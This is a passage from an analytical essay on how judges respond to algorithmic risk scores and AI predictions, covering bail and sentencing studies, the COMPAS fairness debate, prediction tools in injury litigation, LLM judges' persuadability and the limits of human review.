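The policy gave all judges a new recommendation, and it may also have led some to look at the scores for the first time. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of these two changes. Kentucky's scores ran from 0 to 24, and a score of 14 or more counted as high risk. After June 2011, judges received a recommendation for lenient bail for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14. Before then, they received no such recommendation for either. Albright therefore measured how the gap between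 cases on either side of the cutoff changed when the policy began.

Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for defendants just below the line, and by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole. To see how much of the increase came from judges newly reading the scores, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. Judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the judges who newly read the scores, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. For example, if judges had set lenient bail in 40 of 100 such cases before, the recommendation would have raised that number to between 52 and 56.

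Albright also examined people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed hearings. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label gave judges no new information. The rate of lenient bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, which makes leniency less risky for the judge. The study doesn't observe judges' motives, but this explanation fits the misdemeanour cases better than the idea that judges learned about risk. It also means that judges may defer to a tool without thinking it accurate. The data end in 2013, so the study can't measure how long the effect lasted, but Stevenson's figures suggest that much of the policy's effect wore off.

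It is easy to confuse a prediction with a recommendation. Somebody turns a prediction, such as "this claim has a 70% chance of success", into a recommendation, such as "allow this claim", by deciding how high a chance is high enough. Albright's results suggest that a court worried about deference should care at least as much about the recommendation as about the prediction.

Judges follow mistaken advice too. Albright cites research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of sentences calculated on a worksheet. Court staff sometimes made arithmetic errors. When an error made the recommendation too high or too low, the sentence tended to move in the same direction, compared with similar cases without errors.

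### Virginia's scores at sentencing

In 2003, Virginia introduced a score to help judges find low-risk offenders they could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Virginia and Kentucky to argue that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". In their full study of Virginia, published in 2024, they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute this partly to how judges departed from the recommendations.

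Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature had wanted roughly this trade-off. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. If judges had imprisoned them for good reasons that the score left out, reoffending would have risen by more.

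Age, marital status and employment each helped to predict when judges departed from the advice and gave a lighter sentence. Race also helped to predict departures, but with longer sentences for Black offenders, which raises questions of equal treatment that are part of the wider dispute over fairness.

Some of these departures may have been deliberate. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, yet many judges treat it as a reason for mercy. A bail judge may have no grounds for such mercy if the law tells her to consider only risk. A sentencing judge is allowed to weigh what the offender deserves as well as his risk, so she can believe an accurate score and still reasonably decline to follow it. Departures from the score are therefore weaker evidence of a mistake at sentencing than at bail.

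The Virginia scores also lost influence over time, as Kentucky's had. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, reports that Virginia's judges varied greatly in how they used the tool and that a survey found them divided over whether they should use it. A statewide average therefore describes few courtrooms, since some judges may have relied on the score every week while others never looked at it.

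### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare periods or groups of cases that may differ in other ways. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described earlier, avoids this problem. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their colleagues analysed the results. They compared judges with the score on three choices open to the judge: release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one.

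The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. They would have agreed with most of those recommendations anyway, since showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The extra agreement did not measurably change the quality of decisions. Judges with and without the score made both kinds of error at similar rates: requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing people without cash bail who then got into trouble.

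Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial makes a large effect unlikely in that county. But with about 945 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs in 30% of them, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. If the score had spared three in every 100 defendants an unnecessary cash bail, the researchers would probably have missed it.

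The same data suggest that deferring more to the score would have done harm, and judges in Dane County who ignored its recommendation were often right. The score alone made more mistakes than the judges did without it, particularly by recommending cash bail for defendants who would not have reoffended.

Weaker studies from other places point to somewhat larger effects. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that courts and agencies using risk tools locked up fewer people, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 50% of defendants had been detained before, about 39% would be detained afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi understate this reduction by calling it small. But the estimate is not very reliable, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Places often adopt risk tools as part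 of a wider effort to jail fewer people, which could explain much of the fall.

### Judges who do better than the score

Judges can respond to a score in opposite ways, and an average can hide the difference. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well individual bail judges did when they overrode a score. They studied about 60 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain.

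The software's recommendation had some influence on the judges. Where it switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. But the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Of every 100 defendants, the software recommended releasing about 84 and detaining 16. The judges detained about 10 of the 84 and released more than half of the 16.

Some judges are stricter than others, so to assess the overrides fairly, the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared how those 80 behaved with how the 80 with the lowest scores would probably have behaved. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

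For every 100 defendants released, the judges' choices led on average to 2.4 more missing court or being arrested, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the score and did so more fairly.

The good judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the score left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted. They also overreacted to recent events, becoming more likely to detain low-risk defendants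 after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Angelova and colleagues then built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions from the information the score used. The good judges did better than this model, which suggests that their departures reflected real knowledge about defendants. The weaker judges did worse than the model, as the judges in New York had.

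These findings are evidence against expecting a judge's discretion to correct a machine's errors, but the judging they describe was unusually limited. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked questions during it. Bex and Prakken's argument against relying on predictions concerned a judge who has read the contract and heard the witnesses. Such a judge has much more information to add to a forecast, and this study can't show whether she would use it well.

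The results also conflict with those from Dane County, where the judges made fewer errors than the score. The tools, judges and methods all differed, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflict. A court deciding how much its judges should defer therefore has to test its own tool against its own judges.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

In field studies, researchers can rarely identify the cases in which a score misled a judge, but in an experiment they can plant the error themselves. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this with two groups of ordinary people in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

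In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes. For each crime, they saw seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and an assessment they believed came from an AI system. The assessment was correct for the first two crimes and wrong for the third. Half the participants saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment before they saw the assessment. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The table shows the results for the third crime.

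| | Saw the advice first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 28 | 49 |
| Response to the advice: changed it to the correct answer | 26 | 32 |
| Response to the advice: changed it to "medium" | 35 | 32 |
| Response to the advice: accepted the wrong answer | 15 | 10 |

Only 37% of people who saw wrong advice before forming a view judged the case correctly, compared with 66% of those who judged it first. But the second group lost much of this advantage once they saw the advice. The number of them with the correct answer fell from 49 to 32, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

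Few people in either group accepted the machine's answer. Many more moved to "medium", even though every witness statement supported the same conclusion. A researcher who counted only how often people accepted the advice would have concluded that it had little effect.

In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt in nine crimes on a scale from 0 to 100, and the machine's assessment was wrong in three of them. When the statements pointed to innocence and the machine suggested guilt, people who had seen the advice gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for people who had not seen it. After both groups had seen the advice, about 30% of each got all three misleading cases right. In the first experiment, correct advice had also improved the judgments of people who saw it before judging, but the second experiment did not reproduce that benefit.

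If a judge wrote her decision before the software warned her about it, as has been proposed, she would have her own view and a record of it that later reviewers could compare with her final ruling. But these results suggest that she might still abandon a correct view. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should resolve disagreements between the human and the machine. A judge who has written several pages of reasons may be less likely to change her mind than a volunteer who has clicked on "low", but their experiments didn't test that.

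Other laboratory studies found weaker effects. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a program's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%. The participants changed their answers in only 7% of cases. Having already formed a view, or knowing that the program was often wrong, may have made them less willing to change their answers. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people predicted more accurately with a score than without one, but less accurately than the score alone.

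Outside the laboratory, agreement can be far higher. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. The 3.2% figure doesn't measure how often officials would have reached the same rating alone, but the procedure favours agreement because an official needs another person's approval to change a rating.

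Experiments with real judges are rarer. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports one by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan. They gave judges short descriptions of a defendant's offence, record and social background, and gave some judges an estimate of his risk as well. Without the estimate, judges were about 14 percentage points more likely to imprison an affluent defendant (59.5%) than a relatively poor one (45.8%). With it, they were about 17 points more likely to imprison the poor defendant (61.2%) than the affluent one (44.4%).

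The estimate moved the judges' decisions by about 15 points in opposite directions for the two kinds of defendant, so the average probability of prison was about 53% in each condition. An evaluation of only the overall rate would have made it look as if the judges had ignored the estimate. The judges were deciding on paper, and nobody went to prison as a result. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to doubt that a small average effect, like the one in Dane County, always means a small effect on each defendant.

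### When the court checks the judge against the software

American judges can ignore a score without explaining why to a superior or to the software's supporters, but judges in parts of China can face consequences for disagreeing with the software.

In 2015, Chinese courts introduced a system for finding similar cases. A judge uploads a complaint or a record of the hearing, and the software returns comparable judgments, suggests an outcome, calculates an expected sentence and can draft the ruling. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the system was meant partly to supervise ordinary judges more closely and restrict their discretion. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases.

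In November 2024, China's Supreme People's Court introduced a national legal language model called FaXin, built on 320 million judgments, articles and other documents. Ferrari and colleagues, relying on a forthcoming study by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, say that the system flags a judge's decision for supervisory review whenever it differs from the system's recommendation. The system also records the time of every action, and this record counts towards the judge's performance review. The parties do not see the recommendation.

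This arrangement resembles the private warning discussed earlier, except that the warning goes to the judge's superior. In that example, 18 of the 26 flagged decisions were correct. If only the judge sees the warnings, she just has to reread those 18, but if her supervisor sees them, she has to defend the decisions and may find it easier to change them. Kentucky's recommendation seems to have influenced judges by making it safer to agree. An alert to a supervisor also makes it riskier to disagree, so it should produce more deference than any American score has.

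That is an inference from incentives, because Ferrari and colleagues give no figures on how often Chinese judges change a ruling after an alert. They consider it unclear how much AI shapes Chinese judgments overall. Official descriptions may also overstate how much judges use these tools. Shanghai's System 206, which helps judges assess evidence in criminal cases, has come to be used mainly in simple, high-volume cases, and its benefits have been uneven. In Hangzhou, some judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. This requirement puts less pressure on judges than a performance review does, and it at least produces reasons that others can examine.

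If judges conform to the predictions, their rulings will become training data for the next version and make the system look more accurate than it is, as in the earlier example of complete deference.

In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began piloting a more limited tool, software that suggested sentences for drug possession and rape. A suggested sentence is a recommendation as well as a prediction, so Albright's findings apply to it more directly than to a bare risk score. A magistrate can put some of the blame for a sentence on the software only by imposing the term it suggested. A bail decision can also be checked later against whether the released defendant came to court, but no later event shows that ten months was the right sentence and twelve was too long.

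### How to find out whether judges defer too much

Judges defer to risk tools unevenly, so average effects are the wrong measure of whether they defer too much. They often disregard a score, but they respond strongly to a recommendation that protects them from blame. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city deferred too little, given how badly their overrides turned out, though a few were right to trust themselves. In Dane County, more deference would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they think the falling influence of Virginia's tool should calm fears that they will. That is a reasonable reading of average effects, but their review does not cover Albright's study.

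Nearly all of this evidence concerns American risk scores, most of them simple point systems. It is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a language model that predicts the winner of a civil case and writes a persuasive opinion to go with it. A judge can easily set aside a point score, but accepting a finished draft saves her hours of work. The bail studies did not test the effect of that incentive.

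It would take two studies to settle how predictions affect judges' decisions. In the first, sitting judges would decide closed cases from the full file, and researchers would plant errors in some of the predictions. Because the cases are closed, these errors would not affect anyone's liberty or money. An independent panel of judges who had seen no prediction would first identify cases with a clearly correct result. One group of sitting judges would see no prediction, a second a percentage, a third a percentage with a recommendation, and a fourth a draft judgment. Half the judges in each of the last three groups would write down a provisional decision before seeing the advice. The researchers could then measure how often wrong advice turned a correct decision into a wrong one and how often right advice corrected a mistake.

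The second study would use real predictions in working courts and randomise by judge as well as by case, as Raji and Liu suggest. To detect a change of three percentage points in an outcome that occurs 30% of the time, it would need about 3,700 cases in each group, roughly four times as many as in Dane County, and more if it randomised whole courtrooms. It should report results for each judge and each kind of defendant. It should also run for at least five years, because an evaluation of Kentucky's reform that stopped after the first few months would have reported a 13-point success.

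## Whether prediction treats defendants and litigants equally

A prediction tool can improve decisions on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. It can also give a side that can afford it an advantage over one that can't. Arguments about unequal mistakes have mostly concerned risk scores, while those about unequal access have mostly concerned civil claims.

### The dispute over COMPAS

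In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica tested the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it in deciding whom to release before trial. The maker, Northpointe, kept its formula secret, so ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares defendants' scores with whether police arrested them again within two years. The reporters got the scores, from 2013 and 2014, through a public records request. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or more as "higher risk".

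| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False-negative rate: rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision: rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the rating was about equally reliable for both groups. As quoted in ProPublica's response, Northpointe considered the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

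ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated their figures correctly, but they divided the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who were rated higher risk but not rearrested made up 45% of all Black defendants who were not rearrested, and 37% of all Black defendants rated higher risk. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 23% and 41%. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica confused the two totals and wrongly described the 45% as a share of the Black defendants rated higher risk.

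The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a risk-rating system might be unbiased from the judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's. The judge sees only the rating and wants to know how often it is right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to be rated high risk anyway.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data included too many rearrested people. Correcting the error lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error has little effect on the false-positive rates, which count only people who were not rearrested, but it makes the precision figures in the table too high.

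COMPAS did worse on Northpointe's test when ProPublica compared men and women. About 61% of men rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 48% of women with that rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why equal precision can produce unequal errors

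Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to the score could satisfy both sides while the two groups had different rearrest rates. Her proof uses one equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the base rate of rearrest, and PPV is the precision. FNR is the false-negative rate, so 1 − FNR is the detection rate, the share of rearrested people the tool had flagged.

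Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 60% in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, police later rearrest 50 people, 30 of whom the tool had flagged. Those 30 are 60% of its flags, so it flagged 50 people in total. The other 20 were among the 50 people who were not rearrested, so the false-positive rate is 40%.

In group B, police rearrest only 20 people, and the tool flagged 12 of them. Since 60% of flagged people are rearrested in both groups, it must have flagged 20 in total, 8 of them wrongly. The other 80 people in the group are not rearrested, so the false-positive rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. A flag is equally accurate in both groups, but a person who will not be rearrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group A.

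The conflict would disappear only if the tool predicted perfectly or the base rates were equal. In the Broward data, they were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

A court can still choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that if both groups had the same false-positive rate and the same precision, the predictions would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. But with separate cutoffs, the court would treat some defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

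The choice should depend on what the score is for. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence. With Broward's false-positive rates, among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants. If the rating instead led to drug treatment or other help, these Black defendants would get more help than the white defendants. Unequal false-positive rates are therefore most serious when courts use scores to lock people up.

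### Arrests measure policing as well as crime

All these figures use arrests to measure crime, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A tool trained on arrests would correctly predict that people from the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to be rearrested, and a judge might wrongly conclude that they are twice as dangerous. Conviction records have the same problem, and they also reflect the choices of prosecutors and courts.

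Comparing people with similar arrest records doesn't solve this, because the same number of arrests can reflect different numbers of offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates the true number of offences by dividing arrests by the arrest rate. Ten arrests suggest 50 offences if police make an arrest for 20% of offences, but 100 if the rate is 10%.

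Using arrests to measure offending doesn't always make Black defendants look riskier than they are. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. For drug and traffic offences, the paper cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A single correction for biased policing would therefore be wrong for some crimes.

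Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalysed the COMPAS data and concluded that common models increase the racial bias in the data. They also dispute the usual claim that making a score fairer makes it less accurate, arguing that researchers measure accuracy against biased arrest data. This is a good objection because a score that predicts arrests less well might predict crimes better, but confirming that would require better data on who commits crimes.

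Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go too far when they say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of violent offenders, as reported by victims, roughly matched that of the people arrested. But that research covers only violent crime, and the main COMPAS score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony.

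### Judges should face the same test

Defenders of risk scores reply that judges make biased predictions too. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which data-driven tools tended to be more accurate than professionals, and she argues that bad headlines are not a reason to abandon them. Her equation also implies that if a judge's predictions of rearrest are equally reliable for two groups with different rearrest rates, the judge's error rates will differ between the groups. Taking away the score would not solve this problem, and it would make the errors harder to measure because judges don't write their predictions down.

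This reply doesn't show that any particular score is worth using. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put COMPAS's accuracy at around 65%, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice. Judges also use scores unevenly, so a fair score can still lead to unfair decisions. The most useful test is to compare the error rates of judges who see the score with those of judges who don't, for each racial group.

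Unequal errors can affect civil claims too. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every claim either a 70% or a 20% chance of winning, and lawyers take only the 70% claims. In one group of 100 claimants, 60 have 70% claims and 40 have 20% claims, so 50 would win, and lawyers turn away 8 of those 50. In another group of 100, only 10 have 70% claims and 90 have 20% claims, so 25 would win, and lawyers turn away 18 of those 25. The model is equally well calibrated for both groups, but lawyers turn away 72% of the would-be winners in the second group, compared with 16% in the first.

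### Who is paying for prediction in injury claims

Most of the evidence about how the two sides use prediction in 2026 comes from insurers, lawyers and software sellers describing their own business. They know the field well, but many gain from making the other side look powerful or a product look necessary.

Insurers use prediction to identify risky claims early and to choose their lawyers. Insurance Business' *Can AI help combat nuclear verdicts?* describes scorecards that rank lawyers by their results, costs, speed and record in particular courts. But defence lawyers say claimants' firms have moved faster. *Is insurance defense falling behind in litigation's AI arms race?* (Snape, 2026) quotes Ashley Fetyko, a senior partner at an insurance defence firm, who says claimants' firms concentrate their money and staff on the cases that AI flags as likely to produce nuclear verdicts (jury awards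 of at least $10 million).

The largest firms can spend more on AI than small ones can. According to Insurance Journal's *Morgan & Morgan Plans to Spend $1B on AI Platform* (2026), Morgan & Morgan, which calls itself the largest injury firm in the United States, plans to spend $1 billion on AI in the coming years.

*The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reported in October that claimants' use of these tools was raising payouts. Insurance Journal had first published the article in September. It relies mainly on defence lawyers and an insurance executive, who describe firms that test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people. Greg Katz of the defence firm Lewis Brisbois says private equity money helps pay for this. He and others also point to litigation funders' money, but they don't discuss how funders themselves use forecasts.

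One of the article's examples comes from *JuryBall*, a book by three trial lawyers who also offer an app. A victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico was offered $15 million to settle. Mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring at least $77 million, so the victim went to trial, and the jury awarded $485 million. The lawyers chose this example to promote their method, so it is weak evidence of how well it usually works.

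The article also contains evidence against its headline. Nick Kosiavelon, a defence lawyer, describes a case in which Morgan & Morgan lawyers had detailed information about potential jurors within an hour of seeing their names. The jury awarded less than 10% of what the lawyers had asked for. Katz himself says he can't claim that the new methods have "changed the game completely".

Payouts are rising in some areas. *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* (Jergler, 2026) reports that American car insurers' payouts for injuries have overtaken those for vehicle damage for the first time. But higher medical costs could also cause this, and none of these reports compares similar claims with and without prediction.

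If the insurers are right, prediction has moved money from insurance companies to injured people, who are usually much poorer. But the gains may go mainly to people with large claims. Mock jurors cost up to $60 each, so a panel of 1,200 costs up to $72,000, more than half of the $133,000 award in the Predict.Law demonstration. *JuryBall* recommends big data for cases worth more than $500,000. However, PYMNTS reports that AI is making it cheaper to build cases that previously would not have justified the legal expense, which could help people with smaller claims. That report also relies on sources from the insurance side.

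### Whether cheap models narrow the gap

Anyone can now ask a general language model what a claim is worth, which is most useful to people who would otherwise have no advice. But the general models that Saka tested were not well calibrated. An insurer can check a forecast against its own past claims, while an injured person has no way to tell whether a chatbot's 70% forecast is well calibrated.

In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say that clients who use AI develop unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to settle. This evidence also comes from practitioners, who may not like clients questioning their advice. Some of those clients may be right to hold out for more.

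Cheap AI substitutes for mock juries have also done poorly. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* describes 2025 research in which Schweitzer and Salerno asked commercial AI "mock jurors" to predict the outcomes of two cases. The predictions differed widely from human decisions and from each other. The research covered only two cases, and models have improved since, but human mock jurors are still a more trustworthy test for firms that can afford them.

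General models therefore probably narrow the gap in access to forecasts more than the gap in forecast quality. They can also write legal arguments, which may matter more if courts start using language models to help decide cases.

### When the better advocate persuades the machine

In June 2026, two Irish researchers presented a study of how easily language models can be persuaded when they act as judges. An extended version, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), describes the full experiment, which used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so each side had a respectable argument.

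GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200. The researchers then gave 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. They ran about 24,000 trials.

Advocates argued both sides and were assigned to them at random, so each would have won about half its trials if argument quality made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of their trials.

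Reversing the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the models did not always give the same answer even without any arguments. But for almost every judge, the reversal had a substantially larger effect than this inconsistency.

Winning more than half the time is not in itself unfair, because a good judge should be open to persuasion and the stronger advocate may have found a better legal point. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that the real lawyers had used, it beat a version of itself without them in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. This suggests that legal content explains at least part of the effect. But the judges also seemed to respond to things that lawyers did not value. They found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while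 neither of the two law graduates who rated the arguments ranked it last.

The Irish Times article *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports the researchers' warning that parties with better lawyers or more powerful AI advocates would have a systematic advantage. That advantage already exists in human courts. Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether AI judges are more or less persuadable than human ones, because finding out would require experiments on judges. The study therefore can't show that AI judges would make courts less equal than they are now.

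The results suggest that a poorer party without a lawyer could compete fairly well using a cheap model if it is current, but would be at a serious disadvantage with an old one. Claude and Gemini were similarly persuasive. The widest gap was usually between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about a year and a half apart. Newer models may also be harder to sway as judges, though nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

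In a second experiment, each model decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% to 66% of trials when it was shown its earlier answer, compared with 11% to 18% when it was not. GPT-5.1 rarely changed its answer in either condition. A claimant who asks a chatbot about their own case and disputes a low forecast may therefore get a higher one from some models without having a better case.

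### How to find out whether poorer parties gain

The Mexico City trial is the best evidence that prediction can help poorer people. But a neutral party supplied the forecasts, so the trial can't show what happens when an insurer has a good model and an injured person has only a chatbot or no tool at all.

A better test would vary which side has a forecast. An insurer could introduce its prediction tool in one region after another, in random order. In every region, legal advice centres would offer free forecasts to a random half of the people who came with injury claims. Researchers could then compare claims in which neither side had a forecast, only the insurer had one, only the claimant had one, or both did. As in Mexico City, they would also need to follow people who never filed a claim.

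A study should mainly measure how much money each person receives after fees and how long it takes. Experienced lawyers who had not seen any forecast could value a sample of the claims, so researchers could tell whether quick settlements were also fair.

Results should be reported separately for people with and without lawyers, because an overall average could hide a transfer from one group to the other. For example, if 60 claimants with lawyers each gained $1,000 and 40 without lawyers each lost $1,500, the average would not change.

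## Whether human review is a real safeguard

Human review is the most common safeguard for automated prediction. A person must examine the software's output and make the decision. Courts like this arrangement because they can keep the software and still tell a defendant that a judge decided his case. But a judge can comply with many rules requiring human review by glancing at a high score and signing a detention order, which would catch no mistakes.

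To catch mistakes, a reviewer needs enough time to read the file and the authority to depart from the software's output without damaging her career. She also needs information the software did not have, because otherwise she can only repeat its work, probably less accurately. She must give her own reasons, so that the parties or a higher court can see why she agreed or disagreed.

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study were free to override the score, but their hearings were too short for them to learn much. A Chinese judge may have heard every witness, but she has a reason not to act on what she heard if the software reports her disagreement to a supervisor.

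### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Some people want a human to decide even if a machine would be more accurate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, partly meets this demand. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a COMPAS score may not be the determining factor when a judge decides whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

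In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considered whether such a right could be justified on grounds of accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to treat people as individuals, or harm to the rest of society. He concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. One difficulty is that people are already involved in every machine decision, so anyone who demands a human is asking for one at a particular stage. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which he thinks would usually deal better with concerns about discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

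Letting people appeal individual decisions to a human can increase the number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, which sets out Huq's argument, gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that a machine has correctly given their children. Suppose the machine marks 100 exams and gives 10 pupils grades that are too low. Parents appeal 20 grades, only two of which are wrong, and human reviewers raise 10 of them, including those two. This corrects two errors but adds eight, so the total rises from 10 to 16. Defendants who can pay for good lawyers might benefit from human review of risk scores in the same way.

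Solove and Matsumi (2024), by contrast, argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also think automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. But they accept that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument supports having a person decide without the algorithm more than it supports having a person check its output.

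The two sides disagree about fewer cases than one might expect. Huq's argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data. That includes predictions for bail and sentencing but excludes many trials, so he is not proposing that a machine decide whether Xavier was an employee. His argument is more convincing for bail than for sentencing, where a judge also has to weigh what the offender deserves.

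A well-calibrated tool also does little to help the people it misjudges. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into it. A tool with an excellent average record could make the same mistake, so people need a way to correct false information about themselves as well as a right to a well-calibrated tool.

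### Why reviewers often fail

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stressed that people keep their discretion. The remaining seven required "meaningful" review but didn't define the term. They suggested that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

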